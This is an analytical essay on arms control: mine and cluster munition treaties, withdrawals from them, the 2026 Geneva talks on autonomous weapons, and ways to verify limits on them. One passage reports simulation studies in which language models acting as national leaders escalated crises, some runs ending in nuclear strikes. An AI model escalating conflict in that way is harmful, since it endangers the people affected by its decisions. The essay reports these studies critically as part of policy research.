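In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended a conference of 50 governments in Ottawa by inviting them back in fourteen months to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) describes how Canada then worked with campaign groups and a coalition of small and middle powers that already agreed. At the final talks in Oslo in September 1997, the United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea. The other governments refused and went ahead without it. In December, 122 countries signed the treaty, and it came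 into force in March 1999.

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty may "never under any circumstances" use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields. The treaty allows mines that only a vehicle sets off, and charges that a soldier detonates by hand.

Each member files an annual report on its stocks, minefields and progress. A member that doubts another's report can request clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and the members can vote by simple majority to send a fact-finding team. No state can veto this process, unlike in the Biological Weapons Convention, but the treaty has no permanent inspectors or routine visits.

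According to Landmine Monitor (2025), an annual report by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, 94 treaty members have destroyed their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. Greece missed its 2008 deadline and Ukraine its 2010 deadline, and both still have mines. The treaty had 162 members in November 2026, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and both Koreas have never joined the treaty.

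### Cluster munitions and the Oslo process

Cluster munitions are shells, rockets or bombs that open in the air and scatter many small explosives over a wide area. Some fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines. Israel fired as many as four million of these small explosives into southern Lebanon in 2006, mostly in the last days of the war. The CCW's members could not agree on a response, so Norway started separate talks outside it.

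Wan and colleagues list four ways in which the Oslo process differed from the CCW. Governments had to accept the goal before they could negotiate, they set a two-year deadline, they could vote, and campaign groups took part alongside them. The governments adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008, and it came into force in 2010. Wan and colleagues recommend the same route for autonomous weapons.

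The convention bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions, but its definition excludes some weapons. A shell with fewer than ten small explosives is legal if each one weighs more than four kilograms, finds a single target by itself, and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. European armies had shells like this and wanted to keep them.

Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) reports that the Convention on Cluster Munitions has 112 members and that 12 more states have signed but not ratified it. By 2023 the members had destroyed all their declared stocks, 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million small explosives, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Ukraine, Poland and Finland have not joined.

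### How outsiders find violations

Mines and cluster munitions leave evidence that anyone on the spot can examine. Victims go to hospital, deminers find unexploded pieces, and the casings often show the model and the maker. Researchers can then check which armies own that model and who controlled the area. Campaign groups have used such evidence in a yearly report on mines since 1999, and they publish a similar one on cluster munitions. They compare their findings with the reports that treaty members file, so governments know that someone will read those reports.

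The border conflict between Thailand and Cambodia, both members of the mine treaty, shows how this works. On 16 July 2025 three Thai soldiers on patrol stepped on a mine, and more explosions followed over the next six weeks. Thailand said its investigators had found newly laid PMN-2 mines, a type it did not own. Cambodia replied that the mines were old and suggested that floods and erosion could make old mines look new. A British mine expert who had worked in Cambodia studied photographs of the mines and judged that they had been in the ground for a few months at most. He did not think a flood could clean mines and "then bury them tidily again". Thailand sent a formal request for clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and Cambodia answered in October, still denying the charge.

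Collecting this evidence did not require the right to enter a Cambodian base. The evidence did not force Cambodia to admit anything, but other members could use it to judge the case for themselves.

Identifying the user is often harder than identifying the weapon. Investigators found North Korean cluster munitions in Ukraine in 2025, but Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) could not determine whether North Korean or Russian troops had fired them. Nobody has established who used cluster munitions in northern Mali in May 2026. In The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026), a researcher for the monitor said it could not verify allegations that Israel had used them in Lebanon and Palestine, or that Israel or the United States had used them in Iran. Fighting also keeps researchers from reaching most of the evidence. Landmine Monitor has found increasing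 signs that Ukraine is using anti-personnel mines but cannot tell how many.

This method also reveals much less about production and storage. Israel said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer of cluster munitions had stopped making them, but in September 2025 it signed a three-year contract to make them for the United States. That deal became public, but a secret warehouse might go unnoticed for years. The risk is tolerable for these weapons because H, the harm of facing a secret arsenal unprepared, is small. A hidden stock of mines cannot decide a war overnight, and an army that lays them is soon detected. Biological weapons are different, because even an outbreak they cause can be mistaken for a natural one, as happened at Sverdlovsk.

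The monitors are campaigners, so their legal judgements deserve some caution. Their factual findings are more reliable than this might suggest, because they regularly report breaches by members, even though this reflects badly on the treaty they support.

### The states that left

Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, the first state to do so. Later that month the defence ministers of Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia and Poland recommended leaving the mine treaty. They said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had significantly increased and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice".

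| State | Treaty | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lithuania** | Cluster munitions | September 2024 | March 2025 |
| **Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania** | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| **Finland** | Landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| **Poland** | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Finland's prime minister said his country faced no immediate military threat but wanted more versatile ways to prepare for changes. Poland and Finland now plan to manufacture millions of mines, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026). Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in the mine ban treaty.

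Military need does not fully explain these decisions, because the armed forces of three of these countries had recently said they could manage without mines. Finland's forces wrote in 2022 that they did not consider mines a critical capability. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's army said that mines did little against armoured troops, that guarding minefields around the clock would take too many people, and that more modern weapons could achieve the same effect. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country had no need to withdraw, three months before his minister recommended it. The fighting in Ukraine may have changed some minds. Military analysts quoted in The Star's *Landmine casualties hit 4-year high, driven by conflicts in Syria, Myanmar* (2025) thought mines could help Ukraine slow Russian advances. The governments may also have wanted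 to show Russia and their own voters that they would use any means to defend themselves.

The treaty's withdrawal rules gave them a reason to leave quickly. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, but if the state is at war by then, it remains bound until the war ends (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban*, 2025). The negotiators meant this to stop armies from dropping the ban when fighting began, but it also gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave early, even if it has not decided whether it wants mines.

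Ukraine waited too long to withdraw from the Mine Ban Treaty. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty until the end of its war with Russia. Its parliament said Ukraine had joined in reliance on the security assurances that Russia, Britain and the United States gave it in 1994, and that Russia's invasion had fundamentally changed the circumstances. Landmine Monitor argues that a treaty that applies "under any circumstances" applies above all in war, and that the treaty has no provision for suspension. Landmine Monitor's reading of the text is better, but Ukraine's complaint has some force because the treaty binds Ukraine but not its attacker, Russia, which has used anti-personnel mines extensively since 2022.

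Open withdrawal does less damage than secret cheating. Other governments know who has left, when and why, and have six months to argue or adapt. They can also still trust the states that remain. The Soviet Union secretly cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention and stayed in it because leaving would have drawn attention to its programme. Poland and Finland had little to gain from hiding their plans, because a minefield protects a border best if the enemy knows about it. As democracies with a free press, they would also have found hiding them difficult.

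Withdrawal does harm that secret cheating does not, though, because other states can follow the example. Tamar Gabelnick, director of the Cluster Munition Coalition, warned of a "domino effect" and said that Lithuania's exit had already affected the mine treaty (Cluster Munition Monitor (2025)). The order of events fits her view, but the same fear of Russia would explain both decisions. At least 22 members and the UN Secretary-General objected to the five withdrawals, but none of the five states seems to have suffered much for leaving.

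### Testing the conditions for success

Scharre and Lamberth argue that bans hold when states want them and can make them work. States want a ban when a weapon seems horrible and has little military value. They can make a ban work more easily when its rule is clear, they can observe one another's behaviour, and only a few of them need to agree.

| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
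|---|---|---|---|
| **Clarity** | Clear aim, but the limit depends on a designer's intent | Simple rule, with exceptions in the definition | Simple rule, with more exceptions in the definition |
| **Military value** | Low, and dazzlers are legal | Modest for most armies, higher for one expecting an invasion | High against spread-out troops and vehicles |
| **Horror** | Permanent blindness | Civilian deaths long after the war | Civilian deaths during and after the war |
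| **States needed** | Few makers, and the main ones joined | Many, since even rebels can make mines | Fewer, but the main powers stayed out |
| **Record** | No confirmed use | Five members left, and some appear to have used mines | No confirmed use by a member, and one left |

The weapons' military value best explains how well each ban has held, and Scharre and Lamberth also consider it the most important factor. The horror of the weapons explains little, since mines and cluster munitions have killed and maimed vastly more people than lasers have blinded, yet the laser ban is the most secure. Clarity doesn't explain the difference either. The mine and cluster munition treaties prohibit use with the words "never under any circumstances", which is a plainer rule than the laser ban's test of what a designer intended.

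The number of members a ban needs differs from state to state. Finland mainly cares whether Russia has given up mines, and 160 other members cannot make up for Russia's absence. In the earlier condition B > q × H, the benefit B that Finland got from its likeliest enemy's restraint was zero from the start. Finland joined anyway in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines, probably because its European partners pressed it to and Russia seemed less dangerous then. Such a commitment is likely to last only as long as the danger seems remote.

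It is circular to infer a weapon's value from whether its ban held, and then use that value to explain why the ban held or failed. The Estonian and Latvian armies' assessments are useful because they came before the withdrawals. They suggest that official opinion of a weapon can change within a year or so even when the weapon itself has not changed.

In October 2022, when both mines and cluster munitions were already in use in Ukraine, Scharre and Lamberth also described the bans on them as largely successful. This is defensible if success means that member states comply. But they quote the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who doubts that a ban is successful if the states that make or use the weapon have not ratified it. Both bans look much weaker by her standard.

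### Do these treaties affect states outside them?

Supporters say the treaties made the weapons shameful, even for governments that never joined. According to Global Rift, the main holdouts largely avoided using mines for years. Wan and colleagues argue that using cluster munitions now does real harm to the user's reputation, though they do not measure it. In December 2024, 173 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution supporting the mine treaty, and only Russia voted against. The treaty had 164 members at the time, so at least nine of the votes in favour came from non-members. In the United States, the last company making cluster munitions stopped in 2016, partly because of the weapons' bad reputation.

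Sceptics reply that the treaties bind only states that did not need the weapons. India and Pakistan mined their border heavily during a crisis in 2001 and 2002, and Myanmar's army has used mines every year since the first Landmine Monitor came out in 1999. The United States stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused this. In the year to mid-2026, Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used cluster munitions. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), but these figures include old explosives and improvised bombs, so they are a poor measure of whether states obey the ban.

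Sceptics judge the treaties' members too harshly. Britain fired cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003 and gave them up during the Dublin talks in 2008, so it renounced a weapon that its army had recently found useful. Thailand, which had renounced mines but not cluster munitions, used cluster munitions against Cambodia in 2025 while complaining about Cambodian mines in the same conflict. There is no evidence that Thailand laid any mines.

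Ukraine offers the closest comparison, because it belongs to the mine treaty but not to the cluster convention, and it has had urgent reasons to use both weapons against the same enemy. It has used cluster munitions openly but has been less open about mines, and it found a legal argument for suspending the mine treaty. Its main supplier, the United States, belongs to neither treaty, but it announced its first delivery of cluster munitions in July 2023 and its first of anti-personnel mines sixteen months later, in November 2024. Ukraine's membership may be one reason for the gap, since sending mines meant helping a member break its promise. But President Biden had also adopted a policy against exporting mines in 2022, and Ukraine may have needed shells more urgently. At most, the mine treaty delayed the delivery of mines and made both governments more careful about them.

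## The negotiations on autonomous weapons

The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) banned blinding lasers in 1995 but could not agree to ban landmines or cluster munitions, so some governments pursued those bans outside the CCW. The members took up autonomous weapons in 2013 under the same rule, which lets any member block a decision. On 21 November 2026, they agreed to spend two more years writing a text that may or may not be legally binding.

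### What the talks cover

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An example is a drone that an officer sends to patrol ten square kilometres and attack any tank it finds there. A drone does not qualify if its pilot picks out the tank on a video screen, however advanced the drone's software is.

Governments argued for years over which weapons count as autonomous. In September 2026, a group of government experts agreed to describe them as weapons that can identify, select and attack targets, possibly with lethal results, without an operator stepping in. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the official documents, the description excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and when to strike.

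That exception matters in Ukraine, where jamming often cuts the radio link between pilot and drone. Some drones therefore carry software that steers them over the last stretch towards a target the pilot has already chosen. These drones would probably fall outside any agreement that used the experts' wording, although this may be the kind of autonomy armies now find most useful.

Most governments that want new rules favour a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban weapons whose behaviour their users cannot predict, and weapons that target people. For all others it wants limits, such as on the type of target and the area and duration of an attack. Under such a treaty, an army could keep a gun that shoots down drones by itself, but not a quadcopter that searches a town for men of fighting age.

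### Thirteen years of talks

The CCW's members began meeting informally in 2014, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts started work in 2017. In 2019 the group adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles. These affirmed that international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits suffering in war, applies to autonomous weapons, and that people remain responsible for using them. Many governments pressed for a treaty at the Review Conference of December 2021, but it ended without one (Klare, 2022, *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*).

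In November 2023 the members gave the experts until 2026 to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025). Diplomats use "instrument" for any written agreement, from a treaty to a political declaration, so everyone could continue without settling the main dispute. By August 2026 more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026).

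That draft combined prohibitions with regulations. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC commended it in August for reflecting what governments already agreed on, and Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to adopt it as it stood or strengthen it. In March, however, US delegates had refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

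The group's chairman told a UN (2026) meeting that it had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the final version "significantly watered down". According to the report, states should keep the weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, area and time of operation, and make sure where feasible that someone can switch them off. They should also have safeguards against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement too much. But the ICRC observed before the November conference that the experts had only restated general principles of law, because they could not agree on what to ban. Even a ban on unpredictable weapons, which had wide support, was dropped.

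The UN General Assembly, which can adopt resolutions by majority, had meanwhile gone further. In resolution 80/57 it called on CCW members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on them to proceed to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against.

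### The night of 20 November

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with the governments far apart. 日本時事新聞 compares the proposals with the decision they finally adopted.

| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| **Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama** | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
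| **Proposal in the conference papers** | A new protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| **Decision adopted** | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding agreement by the middle of the week (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Campaigners have an interest in a high number, but Reuters also reported about 100 (*Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, The Straits Times, 2026). The CCW has 128 members. The much larger majority in the General Assembly is a poor guide to support for a ban, because a state can vote for negotiations without having decided what it wants from them.

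Løvold (2026) gives the fullest account of the bargaining in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He reports that Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, but a clear majority still backed a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, diplomats had put the proposal's main provisions in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed, and had added "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".

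On Friday the text proposed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. The majority gave up first the framework, then the protocol, and then the presumption that the result would become a protocol. At about two in the morning the screen showed a proposal to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which didn't specify whether the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. The conference ended just before five, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a report in the *Guardian*.

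Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and much of this happened in private. The official document confirms that the members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, but it does not name the states that objected. Reuters independently reported that Russia repeatedly took the floor on Friday to raise objections and propose small amendments.

Under the new mandate, the experts will write the instrument itself, not just its elements as before. They are to set out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, how states can implement it, and whether it needs codifying or developing. In their report, due in 2028, they must recommend a legal form for the instrument, which could be a binding protocol. They will first meet under this mandate from 1 to 5 March 2027.

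The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, spoke of a glass "half full or half empty" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The change of verb probably matters less than it seems, because the same delegates will argue over the same sentences whether they are negotiating or elaborating. Dropping the reference to prohibitions is a bigger loss for supporters of a treaty, because they will now have to persuade governments that can veto every line to restore it.

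### What the major powers wanted

**The United States** argued in its November working paper that a non-binding text would be easier to update as technology changes, and that governments could apply it without waiting for ratification. The policy is older than the current administration. Under President Biden, a State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to start negotiating a binding agreement.

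Russia went further and resisted any negotiations. Its delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to accept them. Russia has long maintained that existing law is enough and that governments should discuss autonomous weapons only in the CCW, where it has a veto.

**Israel** also opposes binding rules and voted against the General Assembly's text in October.

**China** abstained in that vote. Since 2018 it has supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them narrowly, as lethal weapons that nobody can stop once they start and that can learn to go beyond what their users expected. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China would give up almost nothing by joining such a ban.

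**India** voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. It has argued that a binding agreement would be premature and that the CCW is the right place for the discussion. It was not among the five opponents in October 2026.

### Is existing law enough?

The United States points out that existing law already restricts autonomous weapons. Commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take precautions before an attack, and governments must review new weapons for legality. An attack with a weapon that cannot tell a tank from a bus is therefore unlawful. The United States also argues that no single standard of control can suit every system. A gun crew defending a base against a wave of drones may have no time to approve each shot, while a drone circling over a city leaves its operators plenty of time.

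American officials add that autonomy could spare civilians, since software does not panic or seek revenge and may identify targets more accurately. This is possible, but armies have published little evidence from combat to support it. A machine that makes mistakes less often than a soldier could still kill more people if an army uses it to attack far more targets.

Israel's war in Gaza poses difficulties for both sides. According to the Lieber Institute, an Israeli system called Lavender generated the names of tens of thousands of suspected fighters, and officers often spent about twenty seconds on each before authorising a strike. The Israeli military has disputed such reports. If they are accurate, human judgement can become a formality under pressure, which weakens the American argument. But Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because people approved the strikes, and a treaty that only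 required a person to approve every target would have allowed it.

Existing law also helps least with the weapons the ICRC most wants to ban, those whose behavior nobody can predict. A commander can't judge whether an attack with such a weapon will be lawful. If using one is therefore already illegal, a government that obeys the law would lose nothing by saying so in a treaty, and it is not obvious why the United States and Russia should resist.

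### The researchers' campaign

At an AI conference in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh presented an open letter that asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The physicist Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute helped to organise the letter, reported more than 1,700 signatures from AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 from other people (Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*). The total later passed 34,000.

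Their main argument was that autonomous weapons would be cheap. The weapons need no rare materials, so once a major power developed them they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists and dictators. Matthew Meselson had made much the same case against anthrax in 1963, when he said that a rich country should not teach others to kill cheaply.

The letter's claim about chemists and biologists is weaker, since leading Soviet biologists had promoted germ weapons. The signatories also noted that most physicists supported the treaties banning blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space. These treaties are better precedents for what the signatories wanted, since governments banned both weapons before any army depended on them. The signatories did not discuss how anyone would verify compliance with a ban on autonomous weapons.

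In 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies also appealed to the CCW. In 2018, thousands of researchers, along with Google DeepMind, pledged not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons. Google promised that year not to build AI for weapons, after its employees protested against a Pentagon contract, but it dropped the promise in 2025.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of the American government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, focus less on drones than on advanced AI that advises commanders. They cite experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five models in one study escalated the conflict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. A later study found similar behaviour in twelve newer models. These were general-purpose models in invented scenarios, and more capable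 ones have since replaced them, so the results are weak evidence of how a military system would behave now.

Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to work with arms control specialists on ways to define and detect dangerous military systems. They warn that verification was politically unattainable for the Biological Weapons Convention because many companies and governments worked in biology, research skills spread around the world, and most of the work had peaceful uses. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify, because software is intangible and changes quickly. They concede that it may be too early for arms control and suggest that governments could start by exchanging information.

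One argument for keeping humans in charge of weapons appeals to self-interest. Each country might insist that its enemies do so, even if it does not trust those humans, because an unpredictable machine could be worse. That might persuade a general who does not care what AI researchers think. But technical leadership alone would have made little difference in Geneva, where the final dispute was over whether governments would agree to negotiate at all.

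### How 1969 compares

Nixon gave up biological weapons under more favorable conditions than campaigners against autonomous weapons face today. One was access to decision makers, though it was probably not the most important. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who opposed the weapons, had once eaten lunch with Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. The people who run today's AI companies deal directly with governments, and some have used that position to argue for limits. In early 2026 Anthropic, a leading American AI company, sought to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use" and made an agreement with a competitor, OpenAI, that referred to existing policy on human control. Anthropic was able to refuse because it had other customers, which a Soviet biologist did not, but its refusal did not change the policy.

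The military's attitude is a much bigger difference. In 1969 every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs opposed keeping a full biological arsenal. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that President Trump vowed in his 2025 National Security Strategy to dominate autonomous weapons, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth followed in January 2026 with a plan to speed up the Pentagon's use of AI. The demand began earlier. In August 2023 the Biden administration announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years.

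The use of autonomous weapons in combat is harder to judge. According to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting*, both sides in Ukraine have used AI-assisted drones for surveillance, targeting and attack. Reuters also reports such use in Sudan and the Middle East. Fortune (2021) mentioned reports that Azerbaijan and Israel had used autonomous weapons. But "AI-assisted" also covers software that only follows a target a pilot has picked. Even activists told the Associated Press in November that drones that strike independently had appeared only in select instances. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* describes Ukraine's ground robots as firmly under human control.

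Armies are therefore buying autonomous weapons largely for what they expect them to do. This may make it harder to persuade them to accept a ban. By 1969 the US Army had worked on germ weapons for a quarter of a century, and its civilian leaders could see that the weapons added little, which made them easier to give up. Nobody has comparable experience of autonomous weapons. Official opinion could still change if the weapons prove unreliable or start killing their own side.

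Autonomous weapons also have no good substitute. Nixon could rely on nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, but no enemy would believe that he faced nuclear retaliation for sending autonomous drones against a tank column. Remotely controlled weapons are the nearest alternative, as dazzlers were for blinding lasers, but they work less well when the enemy jams the radio or attacks with more drones than there are pilots. A general who expects an enemy's secret autonomous force to overwhelm his own will estimate that H, the harm of being cheated in the earlier condition B > q × H, is very high.

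Finally, Nixon stood to gain from renouncing biological weapons. He was under attack over Vietnam and the sheep killed in Utah, and he could win praise for giving up something he did not need. By contrast, a president who has promised dominance would have to explain backing down. Smaller powers feel the same pressure. The United States and China both declined to sign a declaration on military AI in 2026, and the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each fears restraining itself while an enemy does not.

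A closer parallel from 1969 is tear gas, which Meselson and his colleagues failed to stop because American troops were using it in Vietnam.

### A treaty without the major powers

Campaigners reply that they don't need the United States or Russia. Most users of landmines stayed out of the 1997 treaty, but its supporters believe it shamed some of them into restraint. Løvold concluded after the November conference that states wanting legal rules would have to pursue them elsewhere. They could follow the example of the Oslo process on cluster munitions or ask the UN General Assembly, which can start negotiations by majority vote. It did so for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

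Such a treaty could have some effect on countries that do not join it. Companies there might avoid a weapon that most governments had outlawed, as the last American maker of cluster munitions did, and AI researchers might find it easier to refuse to work on one. The treaty would also settle the law for the many countries that will buy these weapons but not design them.

The objection is that such a ban would bind some states but not their likely enemies. Japan's government argued in 2024 that rules would be effective only if all the countries with advanced technology took part. Its neighbours include Russia, China and North Korea, none of which voted for negotiations in October. If Japan joined a ban without them, it would be bound by a promise that its most likely enemy had not made, as Finland was before leaving the landmine treaty.

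Campaigners have made this argument before. After the failed conference of 2021, Amnesty International UK reported that campaigners saw the same conditions that had produced the landmine and cluster munition treaties, with a powerful minority blocking a willing majority. Austria's foreign minister and New Zealand's disarmament minister were already calling for new law. Five years later, both countries were in the CCW asking for one more year to negotiate.

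## Checking compliance with limits on autonomous weapons

The experts who must report in 2028 on an instrument for autonomous weapons can choose among several kinds of rule, some much easier for outsiders to check than others. Participants in the Geneva talks have paid little attention to this difference. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), Altmann, a German physicist who has studied disarmament since 1985, found it striking that verification hardly featured in this debate, though it had been central to earlier ones on arms control.

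### The same drone with different software

A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can be the same machine, with the same camera, computer and explosive charge. The only difference then is whether the software waits for a person's command before attacking, and a technician can change that in minutes. Some weapons already have both modes. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it dives on a target. It may need a person's approval on one mission and attack by itself on the next.

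Cold War inspectors could usually rely on physical differences. Fujimoto and Benz recall that inspectors under the INF Treaty told the banned SS-20 missile from the identical-looking SS-25 by measuring the neutrons from the warheads. But no instrument can measure whether a drone is able to choose its own targets.

Wreckage from an attack may identify the model of drone, but usually not who or what picked the target. Russia has used its Lancet drone widely in Ukraine, yet Simmons-Edler and colleagues say only that it "reportedly" has AI-based targeting. SIPRI's yearbook (2026) lists autonomous weapons among those "now being routinely used in armed conflicts", but people dispute how common autonomous attacks are, and nobody can settle the dispute by examining wreckage.

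### What a sample of drones would show

Suppose a treaty bans autonomous attack software, and inspectors can open any drone and recognise the banned program. A country has a large fleet, and 1% of its drones carry the program. Each drone the inspectors pick at random has a 99% chance of being clean. The chance of finding at least one violation in a sample of 100 is therefore

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If 1% of the drones in a fleet carried a banned program, checking a random sample of 300 would reveal it about 95% of the time. The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so a few hundred checks could cover ten thousand drones or a million. If 10% of the drones carried the program, a sample of only 30 would reveal it about 96% of the time.

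These odds would deter most governments if the banned item were a missile, but sampling drones reveals only what they carried that day. A government can keep the program on a server and install it nowhere, and inspectors would find nothing however many drones they sampled. Once they have gone, it can send the program to the whole fleet as an update, so breakout would take about as long as the update. Scharre and Lamberth point out that sending an update is far easier than building more missiles.

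Inspectors would probably never get this far. Armed forces would regard a search of their software as much too intrusive, because an enemy who learned how a drone recognises tanks would also know how to disguise them.

### Making an inspection last

Inspectors might not need to see all of the software. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, proposed that they examine only the part of a drone that releases its weapon and trace where that part's commands come from. A short program would check the source of each command. It could accept target coordinates from a navigation AI but take the order to fire only from a human operator. This would hide most of the drone's secrets, but the inspector could confirm only that the order came by radio from the control station, not that a person there gave it. Mittelsteadt also concedes that the parts of existing weapons may be too interconnected to separate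 in this way.

He suggests that inspectors could look for specialised AI chips instead of reading code. A large autonomous aircraft would probably need such chips, but a small drone might need only an ordinary processor. Baker and colleagues note that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military uses, so monitoring big data centres would not solve the problem.

Inspectors could detect later changes to a drone's software with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns any file into a short code. Mittelsteadt ran the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis through a common hash function and got a code of 64 characters. Changing one letter of the text would produce a completely different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the text. An inspector could therefore keep the hash of the software without learning what the software does, then check on the next visit whether the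 software still produces the same hash.

The owner could still change the software after one visit and restore it before the next. Mittelsteadt proposes a device on the drone that continually computes the hash and broadcasts it. Civilian engineers have developed similar checks, known as remote attestation, though *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) warns that the cryptographic keys may be difficult to manage for large numbers of drones. In war, a drone that keeps broadcasting is also easier to find. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers building the check into the drone's chips and notes that the owner could stop the verification at any moment. Stopping it would at least warn the other side, but the warning might not come until the first day of a war.

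### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, gave up on checking drones in advance and proposed checking attacks afterwards. Their treaty would require a person to choose every target and order every attack, and each state would keep evidence that this had happened. The scheme works as follows:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It also records who the operator and the commander were. The state keeps this record.
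2. A tamper-proof device computes a hash of the record and stores it with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box", because its design would be public.
3. The console sends the hash to a second glass box on the drone, which separately logs when the weapon fired. The command has to come before the shot.
4. International inspectors regularly collect the hashes, which tell them nothing about the operation.
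5. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, the inspectors ask for the full records of some attacks. They compute the hashes again, and any altered record will fail to match.

Sampling recorded attacks works much better than sampling drones, because a state cannot change an attack after it has happened. If 5% of the recorded attacks had no human decision behind them, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of these about 95% of the time. Inspectors could also pick attacks that look suspicious. Altmann mentions reactions too fast for a person and swarms that split into more independent groups than the available operators could control.

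The equipment would be cheap, since armed forces already record their remote attacks. The principle dates back to at least 1990, when the American physicist Richard Garwin proposed that NATO and the Soviet Union use sealed declarations of this kind for their conventional forces in Europe, according to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025).

The biggest weakness is that a government that wanted to cheat could use drones without glass boxes, and inspectors would have to learn of the attack from wreckage or victims. One-way drones make checking harder because they destroy themselves along with their target. Altmann proposes that they send their data to the console just before impact, but a government could blame jamming for any missing record.

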